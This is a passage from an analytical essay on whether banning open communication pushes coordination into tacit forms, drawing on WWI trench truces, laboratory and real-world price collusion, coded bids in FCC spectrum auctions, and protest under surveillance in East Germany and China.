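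Northcott and Alexandrova object that the model explains little even if the payoffs are right. Tit for tat predicts one shot in return for one shot and, between two players who both use it, no breaches at all. The soldiers often returned three, and breaches were common. The model also doesn't explain why truces arose in some sectors and not in others. Ashworth's history attributes this mainly to the difference between elite and ordinary units, since truces occurred overwhelmingly where ordinary units faced each other.

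Axelrod had already conceded part of this. He wrote that the moral feelings and rituals of the trenches were new to his theory, and that the experience of cooperating could change what soldiers wanted. Northcott and Alexandrova point out that the soldiers understood reciprocity without game theory. This weakens the claim that the model revealed something new, but it is good evidence that the men were acting on what they expected of each other.

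### How common it was

Northcott and Alexandrova report that Ashworth estimated from regimental and other archives that truces existed about a quarter of the time. In an earlier article, from 1968, he studied two British battalions between 1915 and 1918. Outside major offensives, 35–50% of the sectors they held were quiet and 20–25% were active, while the evidence for the rest was inconclusive. The one-quarter estimate is probably the better guide to how common truces were, since some sectors may have been quiet only because both sides were tired or short of shells.

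For the book, Ashworth talked with veterans and used diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division. He used French and German sources less. The coverage is broad, but a few witnesses cannot describe everything a division of many thousands of men did over several years, and people may be more likely to write down a strange peace than an ordinary day of shooting.

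Veterans' memories are another problem, because Crocker shows that later retellings of the Christmas truce affected what veterans said about it. One wrote in the 1970s that he had never met anyone who took part in the truce, and then described both sides in his own sector calling out Christmas greetings and holding their fire. A documentary maker pressed another veteran, over several takes, to say that the troops could have ended the war. Crocker is criticising the legend of 1914, not Ashworth's book, but the warning applies to any history that relies on old soldiers' recollections. In Ashworth's favour, some of the best descriptions of live and let live, including the one of the ration road, appeared in print as early as 1916.

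### Raids

Headquarters could enforce orders whose results it could check. It could see whether men left their trenches in a major attack, but it could not easily tell whether a rifleman was trying to hit anyone. Asking for physical proof did not always help. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove that it had patrolled no man's land.

Raids were much harder to fake. Between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench with orders to kill or capture the soldiers in it. A raid produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed, and the two sides could not trade these as they might trade wire. Ashworth retells a story, which he notes is fiction, that a trench soldier later wrote about such a trade. British soldiers under orders to raid ask the Germans for a volunteer prisoner, offering money and a stray dog. The Germans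 refuse but give them the body of a man who has just died.

By ordering raids, commanders began to judge outcomes instead of words or noise, much as investigators now screen markets and AI systems for suspicious results. They did not plan this or its effect on the truces. According to Axelrod, the British command adopted raiding to show its French allies that it was doing its part, and also hoped to raise morale and wear down the enemy.

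Raids did more than let commanders verify results. They also killed people, and afterwards neither side knew when or where the next attack would come. Ashworth argued that raids replaced trust with mistrust and could not become a harmless ritual. Headquarters also controlled the scale of retaliation, so the men in the trenches could no longer let the fighting die down. We therefore cannot say how much of the damage to the truces came from commanders' ability to verify results and how much from the violence they ordered.

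According to captions in Ashworth's book, raids did more than anything else to destroy live and let live, but it prevailed in the Vosges for long periods throughout the war. Axelrod's claim that raids "finally destroyed" the system is therefore a little too strong. Tunnelling under enemy trenches and friction between front-line soldiers and other troops in the same army also broke truces. Most of the front had no truce even before raiding increased.

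### Did the ban cause the silence?

Axelrod's account gives some support to the idea that suppressing open coordination shifts it into unspoken forms. Commanders suppressed verbal truces, and wordless methods proved "more effective in the long run". *Peace in the Midst of Hell* (2005), DeSantis's article in a student history journal, argues more directly that soldiers found discreet ways to keep the peace after commanders forbade open fraternising.

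The dates make this less convincing. The quiet ration hour came in November 1914, before the Christmas truce and the punishments of the following months. Reason's *World War 1* quotes a message of 5 December in which General Sir Horace Smith-Dorrien warned British commanders that troops close to the enemy "slide very easily" into a "live and let live" theory of life. He was describing something that already existed. Letters in Crocker's dissertation show friendly contact in the same weeks. In one sector, British soldiers used a German's tin chimney for target practice, and the German waved a stick or rang a bell to show whether they had hit it.

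Soldiers continued to communicate openly afterwards. DeSantis describes a 1915 arrangement in which a whistle was the signal that men of the Liverpool Scottish and the Germans opposite could safely leave their trenches to exchange food, without the colonel knowing. Another group of Germans threw over a stone with a letter attached, apologising for a large bomb that they had orders to fire and promising to blow a whistle first. EHNE, an online encyclopedia, reports that fraternisation increased substantially as the war went on, which is hard to reconcile with Axelrod's claim that verbal arrangements became rare.

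So tacit truces existed before the ban and alongside the open ones. The ban may still have made them more common, but Ashworth's battalion figures start in 1915, so there is no earlier level to compare them with. Even a clear rise would have another possible explanation, since the armies had only just dug in when the first bans came and needed time to learn each other's habits. A fair test would compare sectors where officers tolerated open truces with sectors where they punished them.

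It is equally uncertain whether cooperation shrank overall, but the ban probably narrowed what soldiers could arrange. Men who met and talked could bury their dead together or agree to repair their trenches, while predictable fire mostly let them avoid getting shot.

The harmless firing is the better candidate for displacement. One infantryman described a machine gun shooting at the enemy's rear line "to conceal our lack of activity", which is direct evidence that soldiers put on a show for their superiors. But they did this because headquarters demanded aggression. A ban on talking to the enemy would not have been enough to produce the firing, because the gunners could have obeyed it without shooting at all.

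## Firms that may not talk about prices

The generals on the Western Front objected to a quiet sector however the soldiers had arranged it, but under competition law it matters how firms arrive at a price. In most countries, rival firms break the law if they agree on a price, but usually not if they reach the same high price by watching each other. Firms therefore have a good reason to coordinate without words, and researchers can judge from their prices how well they do it. Researchers can also run laboratory markets with and without communication, which makes markets the best-measured human case of forbidden communication.

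### What the law forbids

Talk between firms is usually the "smoking gun" in a competition case, according to *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012). If prosecutors can prove that rivals fixed prices by talking, they generally don't have to show that the talk did harm. Without that proof, their case is much weaker, even if every firm charges the same price. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019), drawing on the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, similarly says that the law targets direct communication rather than the high prices that may follow from it. It also warns that the legal definition of collusion is highly ambiguous.

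There are practical reasons for drawing the line here. Petrol stations that compete fiercely will still raise their prices on the same day if crude oil becomes more expensive, so matching prices are weak evidence of an agreement. A court can order two managers to stop phoning each other, but it would struggle to write an order against unspoken coordination, because it can't sensibly tell a petrol station to ignore the price across the road.

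Economic theory gives less support to the line between firms that have spoken and firms that haven't. A cartel (a group of firms that secretly agree on prices) cannot sue a member for undercutting the others. As in the trench truces, members cooperate only because cheating would bring losses later, and those losses are the same whether or not the firms have spoken. But many arrangements could last this way, and if talk matters, it is probably because it helps firms find one and trust each other to follow it.

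### Markets with and without talk

Fonseca and Normann tested this with 168 students at the University of Exeter, who played sellers in groups of two, four, six or eight. In each round, 300 simulated customers bought one unit each from the cheapest seller, at any price up to 100. Sellers who tied for the lowest price split the sales, and the others earned nothing. There were no production costs. Most groups played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. They did not know beforehand that they would be able to talk.

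In theory, whether a group can keep the price at 100 depends on its size and the chance that the game continues. Suppose *n* sellers equally split a total profit of 1 in each round. A seller who charges 99 takes nearly all of the profit once, then earns nothing if the others respond by cutting their prices to zero for good. If the game continues after each round with probability *d*, sharing is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *d*) and cheating is worth about 1, so sharing is better if *d* is at least 1 − 1/*n*. In the experiment, *d* was 5/6, or about 0.83, from the 21st round of each phase.

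| Sellers | Continuation probability needed | Average price in silence | Average price with talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Letting sellers talk raised prices in all 24 markets. Groups of four had enough incentive to keep prices high without talking, but their prices collapsed within about five rounds. Groups of eight should have failed to keep prices high even when they could talk, yet their prices still averaged 55. So the incentive to cheat explains little of the difference in prices between sellers who could talk and sellers who couldn't.

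The chat logs show that sellers in 14 of the 24 markets agreed on a price of 100, and all of them charged it in the first round of talk. In five groups, the sellers took turns charging 99 while the rest charged 100, and nobody broke the arrangement. In the silent rounds that Fonseca and Normann analysed, no market reached a price of 100, even with only two sellers.

Sellers also used the chat to repair agreements. One seller who had undercut its only rival apologised and offered to let the rival take the next round's sales. In eight of 19 cases where someone broke an agreement to charge 100, the price was at least 99 in the following round. Talk did not always save the agreement. A group of eight kept the price at 100 for twelve rounds, until one seller undercut the rest. The other sellers threatened a price war but kept giving the cheat another chance. By the time two of them carried out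 the threat, others had started cheating too.

What people can talk about also matters. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020) compared verifiable facts about what firms had done (hard information) with unverifiable statements about what they would do (soft information). Hard information raised prices only slightly, while soft information raised them substantially. This fits the chat logs, which are full of unenforceable promises.

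### What a fine would do

In Fonseca and Normann's main experiment, sellers could not choose whether to talk, and talking carried no penalty. Talking raised the average price by about 43 points when there were two sellers and by about 75 points when there were four, so four sellers would lose more by giving it up. If talking carried an expected fine equivalent to 50 points on the price, two sellers would on average do better to stay silent, and would still charge about 50. Four sellers would keep talking. If the expected fine rose to 80, the four sellers would stop too, and their price would fall from about 81 to 6.

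By this calculation, a fine causes sellers to switch from talking to coordinating silently mainly when there are only two of them. With four or more, the fine either fails to stop them from talking or suppresses coordination almost completely. The calculation assumes that sellers who chose not to talk would coordinate no better than they did when the experimenters prevented them from talking.

Earlier experiments let sellers decide whether to talk at the risk of a fine. They mostly examined leniency, a reduced fine for a firm that reports its own cartel. According to Fonseca and Normann, these studies all used three sellers, so they could not show how the choice between talking and staying silent changes with the number of sellers.

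Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran another experiment in which firms chose how much to produce instead of what to charge. Two firms again found it easier to collude tacitly than four or six did. Firms that can collude tacitly have less need of a cartel, so the cartels that authorities catch probably come disproportionately from markets where tacit collusion is difficult. Studying only those cases would make communication look more necessary for collusion than it is across all markets.

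### After a cartel ends

Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for six groups of four sellers, who talked first and then had to continue in silence. These groups averaged 89 while they could talk and still averaged 67 after the experimenters switched off the chat. Other groups of four played both phases in silence and averaged 2.8 in the first and 5.7 in the second, so practice alone does not explain the 67.

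The average of 67 combines some markets that held their price with others that lost most of it. Prices also drifted downward during the silent phase, so they might have fallen much further in a longer experiment. The difference is very large, but the comparison is only suggestive because there were just six groups of each kind.

The economist Joseph Harrington gave another reason to expect high prices after a real cartel ends. In a 2004 article that Fonseca and Normann cite, he argued that the way courts calculate damages gives firms an incentive to keep prices up. Courts may estimate the overcharge by comparing the cartel's price with the price after it ended. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cartel sold a million units at $100, and the competitive price was $60. The estimated overcharge is $40 million if the price falls to $60 once the authorities expose the cartel, but $20 million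 if the firms hold it at $80 during the court case.

A high price after a real cartel ends could therefore mean that the firms have learned to trust each other, that they want to pay less in damages, or that they never stopped talking. The last two explanations don't apply to the laboratory experiment, because the students faced no damages and had no way to send messages. Its result supports the idea that an understanding can outlast the conversations that created it, as a convention can in Lewis's account.

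### Petrol prices in Perth

The petrol market in Perth, Western Australia, is good evidence that four sellers can sometimes keep prices up without talking to each other, although the laboratory results suggest they have little hope of doing so. Byrne and de Roos studied 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations there between 2001 and the start of 2015. Four retailers, BP, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles, ran about two thirds of the stations.

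Since 2001, a state programme called Fuelwatch has required every station to submit its next day's price by 2 pm. The government publishes the prices that afternoon, and stations cannot change them for 24 hours after they take effect. The programme was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, and Byrne and de Roos estimate that 10 to 15% of shoppers check it each day. But it also worked much like the loudspeaker in the baker and butcher experiment, because every retailer could see every price and knew that its rivals could too.

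Petrol prices in Perth moved in cycles. Most stations raised their prices sharply, by about 11 cents a litre on average, and then cut them a little each day until the next jump. Every station wanted the jump to happen, but none wanted to jump alone, because it would be stuck with an uncompetitive price for at least a day.

An oil price shock disrupted the cycle in 2008. In April 2009, BP restarted it by raising prices across its whole network on Wednesdays, and its rivals followed on Thursdays. In August, Caltex moved its price increases to Friday, and BP's other rivals followed. BP stuck to Wednesday for four months, which left its prices 10–15% above its rivals' for two days every week. It gave up in December, and the cycle became unstable.

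In March 2010, BP made no Wednesday price jumps for one week and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday instead. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles all jumped on Thursday, while BP went back to Wednesday with only some of its stations. Using only some stations reduced BP's loss from leading, because most of its network no longer had to be expensive a day early. Rivals could read the new price from the leading stations and usually matched it to the cent the next day.

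About ten weeks later, BP skipped Wednesday again. This time Caltex jumped on Thursday without the signal, but Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. Byrne and de Roos interpret this as an experiment that revealed who still needed BP to go first. When BP skipped Wednesday in later weeks, Woolworths and Coles jumped on Thursday too. BP gradually led with fewer stations and stopped leading in August 2012, more than three years after the first Wednesday jump. From then on, all four firms raised their prices on Thursday at the same time, although each had to submit its prices before seeing the others'.

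They also settled on a standard cut of exactly two cents a day between jumps. BP tried this for three months in 2009 and returned to it in March 2010. By January 2012, about nine in ten BP, Woolworths and Coles stations made such cuts, as did two thirds of Caltex's. Because the size of the cuts was fixed, a higher price on Thursday meant a higher price all week.

The average margin over the wholesale price rose from 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards. Part of that rise was a national trend. Relative to other Australian cities, Perth's margin grew by 1.0 to 3.5 cents, or 19–64%, depending on the years and weeks included.

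After BP stopped leading, the firms matched each other's Thursday prices less exactly, but they developed a way to correct mistakes. If a station had charged two cents more than the typical price on Thursday, it tended to cut by four cents on Friday instead of two. Margins kept growing at about the same rate. So the firms had replaced a public signal with an unspoken routine based on precedent.

Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out secret phone calls between the firms. But a secret agreement would not easily explain why Woolworths and Coles missed the Thursday price jump in 2010, or why BP spent four months charging more than everyone else. Such arrangements may take years to form. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026) describes petrol firms that bargained through their prices for three years, with several price wars, before they reached a stable arrangement.

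The ban on talk was in place throughout, and Byrne and de Roos report no major change in policy, demand or market structure between 2009 and 2015, so this is not evidence that the ban caused the silent coordination. BP's change of strategy is what needs explaining, and its timing had no obvious connection to closer monitoring of what firms said to each other.

### Messages in the digits

Bidders in a US government auction used prices to communicate much more directly. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone frequencies in 493 numbered local markets. Bidding on all the licences stayed open at the same time, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (1999), Cramton and Schwartz, two economists who had advised the Justice Department,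 searched the auction's 23,157 bids for hidden messages.

Their clearest example involves two companies, USWest and McLeod, that both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. After the two had outbid each other there for several rounds, USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder for 35 rounds. McLeod could see from the last three digits that the bid was a response to its bidding in Rochester. McLeod had to bid $58,000 more than before to win Waterloo back, and then bid for Rochester again. USWest responded with a bid of $62,378 on another of McLeod's markets, and McLeod gave up Rochester.

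This is coded coordination, because the bidders sent a message inside a number they had to submit anyway. The code was easy to break once anyone looked for it. But Cramton and Schwartz also found bidders who punished rivals in the same way without a code. When NextWave outbid NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast suddenly bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than a hundred rounds. NextWave could work out the reason from the timing.

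Cramton and Schwartz identified 37 disputes in which a bidder used such threats. The threats worked in 12 of the 23 cases with codes and in 7 of the 14 without, so the success rate was almost the same. The two groups may not be quite comparable, because coded bids were easier to find and the researchers counted uncoded ones only when the pattern was fairly obvious. They also stress that their evidence about bidders' intentions is circumstantial.

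AT&T is the bidder most relevant to the question of displacement. Early in the auction it used a code to drive a rival out of Birmingham, Alabama, and afterwards it made its threats without codes. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that such a large company had much to lose if codes attracted the FCC's attention. If they are right, AT&T moved from a detectable signal to a more ambiguous one because it expected someone to be reading its bids. But this is only one company, and Cramton and Schwartz inferred its motive from its bids.

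The direct cost to taxpayers seems to have been small. Prices for licences won after successful threats were only $12–18 million below what the researchers' models predicted, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. But the threat of retaliation might have discouraged rivals from bidding at all. Six companies that regularly used such threats won about 40% of the spectrum. In the part of the auction open to large firms, they paid about $2.50 per resident covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Without Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, the figure for everyone else falls to $3.58.

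The Department of Justice (1998) alleged that the bidder Omnipoint had used three-digit codes to reach an agreement with a rival, in violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing. The department sued two other companies on the same day, and said such agreements had reduced the price of licences in Indianapolis, Toledo and Lubbock. The companies settled without admitting or denying guilt (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases*, 1998). So firms can break the law without exchanging a word, if someone can show that they used numbers to send messages.

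The FCC then introduced "click-box" bidding, in which companies chose from a short list of amounts, typically nine, and could no longer pick the last digits. Cramton and Schwartz expected retaliation to continue because it did not depend on the digits. Their companion article, *Collusive Bidding* (2000), attributes the problem to the full disclosure of bids, which let bidders see whom to threaten and whether the threat had worked.

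*Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) gives a supporting example from a later auction, held in 2006 under click-box rules. After Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii, T-Mobile immediately took back the Hawaii licence and also bid on one that Cavalier held in Columbia, Missouri, where T-Mobile had shown no interest before. Cavalier reclaimed Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again.

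In 2008, the FCC also hid the bidders' identities until the auction was over. Using their strictest definition, Bajari and Yeo found 38 cases of retaliation in the 2006 auction and 17 in 2008, although companies made more than twice as many bids in 2008. The rate fell from about 23 per 10,000 bids to about 5. Some of the 17 may be coincidences, since a company that does not know who outbid it can hardly choose the right target. If all 17 were coincidences, and coincidences were equally common per bid in 2006, they would account for about 8 of the 38 cases.

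Bajari and Yeo do not treat this as proof, because the licences and the companies also differed between auctions. The pattern still makes sense. Bidders could make threats without the coded digits, but hiding the names removed information that even an uncoded threat needs. If displacement occurred, uncoded threats should have become more common after the digits were removed. It isn't clear that they did, because Cramton and Schwartz defined retaliation differently, so their count for 1996–97 cannot serve as a baseline.

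### A ceiling that became a target

Sometimes a regulator supplies the focal point. In the 1980s, many US states set a maximum interest rate for credit cards. In the working paper *Price ceilings as focal points for tacit collusion*, the economists Christopher Knittel and Victor Stango report that well over half of the card issuers facing a ceiling charged exactly the maximum.

Banks could all charge the ceiling rate without coordinating. Suppose the ceiling is 18%. A bank that would otherwise charge 21% will charge 18% because the law forbids more. The suspicious case is a bank that would charge 15% in a competitive market but charges 18% because it expects its rivals to do the same. Knittel and Stango built a statistical model to separate the two cases, and concluded that a significant share of issuers charged the ceiling rate when they would have charged less in a competitive market. Issuers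 were less likely to collude when the ceiling was high, and more likely to when a few firms dominated the state's market.

The published version, *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion* (Knittel and Stango, 2003), adds that tacit collusion at the ceilings was widespread in the early 1980s but had become harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became more national. A state's ceiling is presumably a poor focal point for banks that compete with lenders from other states.

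Canadian petrol prices may be a similar case. A study quoted in Knowledge Problem's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, which introduced price ceilings, with cities in Ontario and Quebec between 1999 and 2007. The ceilings were associated with higher prices. The researchers suggested that firms might have used the ceilings as focal points, but they lacked the firm-level data needed to confirm this.

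These ceilings did not make anyone stop talking, so they are not examples of displacement.

### Does enforcement teach firms to do without words?

The best argument for banning firms from talking about prices is that most firms are bad at coordinating silently. Fonseca and Normann's results strongly support this for markets with four or more sellers, where prices without talk were close to zero. The opposing argument is that firms learn to coordinate silently when talk is punished, and authorities can then neither see nor prosecute the coordination.

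The laboratory evidence gives little support to the second view. Over two silent phases, sellers who had never been able to talk learned almost nothing about coordinating. Those who coordinated well in silence had learned to do so by talking. A ban on talking must therefore start early to prevent this learning, because firms keep what they have already worked out. With four sellers, the average price was about 75 points lower when they had not yet talked than when they could talk. Stopping sellers from talking once they were used to it lowered the price by only 22 points.

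But the students had 53 rounds, while BP and its rivals had more than a thousand daily prices between April 2009 and August 2012. These firms also included a dominant one that could afford to lead on price. Firms can evidently learn to coordinate without the conversations the students needed, given enough time and good information about each other. The laboratory result therefore doesn't show that four sellers can never coordinate without talking.

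The ban might still have encouraged this learning in Perth, since BP might have telephoned its rivals if that had been legal. If so, enforcement caused some displacement, but it also delayed the rise in margins by years. Testing this would require a similar city where petrol companies could legally discuss prices, and no such comparison exists.

Authorities can also target the information that firms use. Australian authorities brought a case over Informed Sources, a private service through which petrol retailers shared their prices. The model in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) suggests that removing only one retailer from such a service may not disrupt coordination. Hiding prices from everyone can also hurt consumers. Perth's retailers watched each other's prices through a website built to help drivers, who would lose that information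 if it closed.

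## Protest under surveillance in East Germany and China

The petrol companies in Perth could see what their rivals were doing every day, but opponents of a dictatorship usually know much less about each other because saying what they think could land them in prison. The economist Timur Kuran called this hiding of opinions preference falsification. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argued that people who come to dislike their government keep quiet about it as long as the opposition seems weak, which keeps the opposition looking weak. A government can then appear secure until some minor event makes the opposition look slightly bigger and public support for the government collapses.

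Suppose eight people work in a factory and all want to protest. One will do it alone. Two will join if they see two other protesters, and the remaining five need to see three, four, five, six and seven respectively. On most days one person protests and the rest stay at work. One morning a passer-by stops beside the protester to tie a shoelace. The two workers who need to see two protesters mistake the passer-by for a second one and join. When the passer-by leaves, three protesters remain, which is enough for the next worker to join, and eventually all eight are protesting, even though none of them has changed their opinion of the management.

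Someone who had read all the workers' letters the day before would probably have expected one protester. Frightened people don't write down what they would do if others went first, so surveillance can prevent the watcher from learning what it was meant to reveal.

### Mondays in Leipzig

Half a million East Germans revolted in June 1953, and the regime put down the revolt by force. After that, mass demonstrations were unheard of for 36 years, until 1989 (Lohmann 1997, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*).

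From the early 1980s, a small congregation met every Monday at St Nicholas' Church (the Nikolaikirche) in Leipzig to pray for peace. On 4 September 1989, around 1,200 people gathered there with banners, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!*. Agents of the Stasi, the East German secret police, tore the banners down and made arrests. But the Monday crowds grew to about 10,000 by early October.

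On 9 October, the authorities expected violence and prepared with a massive deployment of security forces. *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig* (Schneider, 1990), an eyewitness account, describes the 70,000 demonstrators as "fearful yet unyielding". They stayed peaceful, and local leaders held back. More than 300,000 people came on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell three days later.

Dale's *Of 'Raisins' and 'Yeast'* quotes a Stasi general's complaint that the peace prayers "don't need to be organized any longer" because people had got used to going. The prayers had become a convention in Lewis's sense. Nobody had to announce the time or place, so the Stasi could not stop them by arresting an organiser or intercepting a leaflet, although it knew exactly where to send its agents on Monday evenings.

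Dale points to the words "any longer". During the 1980s, the pastors Christian Führer and Christoph Wonneberger had defied their church superiors and threats to their lives so that critics could keep speaking there. When Führer and a church superintendent gave in to pressure and cancelled the prayers in 1988, opposition activists resisted. Most of the people who turned the prayers into protests in early 1989 had applied to emigrate. They had noticed that the state expelled dissidents, and they wanted to be expelled too. So the silent coordination of autumn 1989 relied on years of open argument and organising, much as the students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment could keep prices high in silence after they had talked.

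Repression probably helped make the church the meeting place. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* explains that people could at first express their anger only in the relative protection of church buildings. They went there partly because they could speak, so if the Stasi drove opposition into churches, much of that opposition was still spoken, but in a safer place.

### Friends, organisers and the size of the crowd

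Opp and Gern (1993), in *Dissident Groups, Personal Networks, and Spontaneous Cooperation*, used a representative survey of Leipzig residents from autumn 1990 to find out who had demonstrated and why. Political discontent mattered a great deal, particularly among people who thought their own participation would make a difference. Opposition groups had little influence on the general population, while groups of friends were the most important setting for bringing people into the demonstrations. Expecting repression did not affect whether people took part. Opp and Gern proposed a "spontaneous coordination model", in which discontented people ended up in the same place at the same time without needing much encouragement.

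The dates of the opposition's meetings support them. The leaders of New Forum, the best-known opposition group, and of Leipzig's other civic groups met on 24 September, the day before the first of the thirteen consecutive Monday demonstrations that Lohmann counts. They scheduled their next meeting for 22 October, and by then the demonstrations had helped to force out the country's leader, Erich Honecker. Some activists were worried about the crowds, and one asked people to stay at home.

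Dale accepts that these groups did not mobilise the Leipzig demonstrations directly, but thinks the idea of a spontaneous revolution is overstated. One researcher's record of protests across East Germany shows that political groups organised the great majority of them until at least October. A printer in the postal service ran off a bale of New Forum leaflets at work as a favour to a colleague. On a single day, 190 people visited the flat of one of the group's founders, despite a high risk of arrest. Much explicit coordination therefore continued under Stasi surveillance. Even in Leipzig, where strangers coordinated with each other silently, friends often persuaded each other to go in ordinary conversations.

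Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, put more weight on the crowds. She studied 42 Monday demonstrations between 1989 and 1991 and treated them as an informational cascade, in which people learn from what others have visibly done. Each turnout revealed previously hidden information about how bad the regime was. Once this information was public, the regime could not survive, and the demonstrations slowly died away because they had less left to reveal.

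These accounts can be combined, even though their authors disagree. A familiar church and hour can explain how the first thousand people found each other, but not why 300,000 came nine weeks later, since the church and hour had not changed. The growing size of the crowd probably drew the others.

The sharper disagreement is about what demonstrators believed. Karl-Dieter Opp theorizes that people join because they overestimate their own influence. Lohmann answered with a model of ten people who each know their own cost of demonstrating, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The regime falls if at least three of them turn out, and its fall is worth 1 to everyone. A person should go if their cost is lower than the chance that exactly two of the other nine go, since only then does their own turnout decide the result. If everybody with a cost below *c* goes, that chance is 36*c*²(1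 − *c*)⁷, and expectations are consistent when it equals *c*.

Three values satisfy this condition:

| Share who turn out (*c*) | Chance that the regime falls |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 3.6% | about 0.5% |
| 28.2% | about 57% |

Lohmann calculated the first column, and the second follows from it. In all three rows, people have the same grievances, face the same drawbacks to protesting, and judge their own influence correctly. The rows differ only in what people expect of each other. The protests can be explained without assuming that people overestimate their influence, and overestimating it doesn't reliably raise turnout. If people overestimate their influence by 10%, turnout rises from 28.2% to 29.7% in the last row but falls from 3.6% to 3.2% in the middle one. A time and place that everyone knows could plausibly move a city from one row to another without changing anybody's mind about the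 government.

Opp replied that surveys are better evidence of what protesters thought than a model with unrealistic assumptions and no data. That is fair, but Lohmann had also pointed out that the respondents answered after they knew they had won. The same problem affects the finding that fear of repression was irrelevant, since someone who remembers a peaceful victory may not accurately remember how frightened they were beforehand.

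### What Chinese censors delete

The Chinese government has tried to prevent this kind of growth by controlling what people can read about each other. *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) measured what the government was trying to stop. The researchers' software downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors got to them, and then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. The main sample covered 85 topics and nearly 3.7 million posts, from which the researchers randomly selected 127,283 for further analysis.

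Online discussion tends to come in bursts, so the researchers looked for days on which a topic suddenly attracted far more posts than usual. They found 87 bursts and traced each one to an event. Two people independently sorted the events into categories, including government policy and events with potential for collective action such as protest, and agreed on 86 of the 87. For each burst, the researchers took the percentage of posts that censors deleted during it and subtracted the percentage deleted on the same topic at other times. This difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with potential for collective action, −1 point for government policies and −4 points for other news.

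Censors removed posts about protests whether the writers supported the government or attacked it. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation started a rush to buy salt, and censors removed posts about that too. The rumour had nothing to do with the state, but it led large numbers of people to act together without the state's direction. But harsh criticism of officials did not make a post more likely to be deleted.

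This is slightly surprising if Kuran is right, because people who read a post attacking the government also learn that others share their views. The censors seem to have worried less about people learning that others were angry than about people learning where others were gathering. But King and colleagues could not measure self-censorship or the effect of arresting bloggers, and people may have kept their most dangerous opinions off the internet.

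Some censorship clearly pushed people into using codes. Chinese websites ban references to "June 4", the date of the 1989 massacre around Tiananmen Square, so people write "May 35" instead, as China Books Review (2024) reports. Others write "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese for "harmonious society", an official slogan. These tricks get past automatic filters, but King and colleagues conclude that clever phrasing does not get past the human censors, who read the posts afterwards and deleted most of what they objected to within a day.

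Göbel and Steinhardt (2022), in *Protest Event Analysis Meets Autocracy*, found much less censorship on Chinese social media than people often assume, except of protests against the regime itself. They cite an estimate that censors remove less than 7% of protest-related posts on Weibo, a large social media platform, after publication. Most people with a grievance about wages or a building site can apparently still read about others who share it.

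### Protest by the calendar

Even if censors delete an invitation to a demonstration, people can still gather on a date they all know. Governments supply some of these dates. Pfaff and Yang, in *Double-edged rituals and the symbolic resources of collective action*, describe how communist leaders in Eastern Europe and China planned to celebrate the political anniversaries of 1989, and how dissidents used those anniversaries to condemn the system.

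Carter and Carter (2020), in *Focal Moments and Protests in Autocracies*, turned this into a theory that closely resembles the claim about displacement. A well-known date helps people coordinate, but it also lets the police know when to expect them. Carter and Carter argue that the benefit to protesters outweighs the warning to police when the threat of repression is greatest, because that is when explicit coordination is most dangerous.

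They tested this with the anniversaries of failed Chinese democracy movements, and found nearly 30% more protests on those days than on a typical day. The probability of a spike in protests rose by nearly 50%. Other political, cultural, ethnic and religious anniversaries had no such effect. In *Tiananmen’s Other Children*, an article for general readers, the Carters list five failed democracy movements, beginning with the Democracy Wall protests of 1978. On 4 June 2017, for example, hundreds of people marched in the north-western city of Hanzhong. They said they wanted unpaid benefits from a steel plant, but their banner read "The Government Works for Me!"

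A case like that is hard to interpret. The marchers may have chosen the date because they expected others to notice it or because it meant something to them personally, or they may have marched that day because the steel plant owed them money. The Carters mention that activists use anniversaries to keep memories alive, which gives people a reason to protest on 4 June even if they expect to be alone. Four of the five movements also date from late November or December, so a fair comparison has to allow for anything else that brings people out at that time of year.

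A rise in protests on certain dates also doesn't show that repression caused people to use them, since people in free countries demonstrate on anniversaries too. A proper test would compare places or periods where explicit coordination was more or less dangerous, and check whether anniversaries mattered more when the danger was greater. The Chinese result is consistent with displacement, but the daily counts would look much the same if people simply cared about the dates.

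### The police have calendars too

The state was nearly twice as likely to repress protests on these anniversaries as on other days. Whether protesters gained by choosing them depends on how often the police normally intervene. If 100 protests take place on ordinary days and the police break up 10%, 90 are left. With 30% more protests and double the rate of repression, the same number of anniversaries would have 130 protests, and the police would break up 20%, leaving 104. But if the police normally break up 30%, the ordinary days leave 70 protests and the anniversaries only 52. Under these assumptions, protesters lose by using the anniversary once the usual rate is above about 19%.

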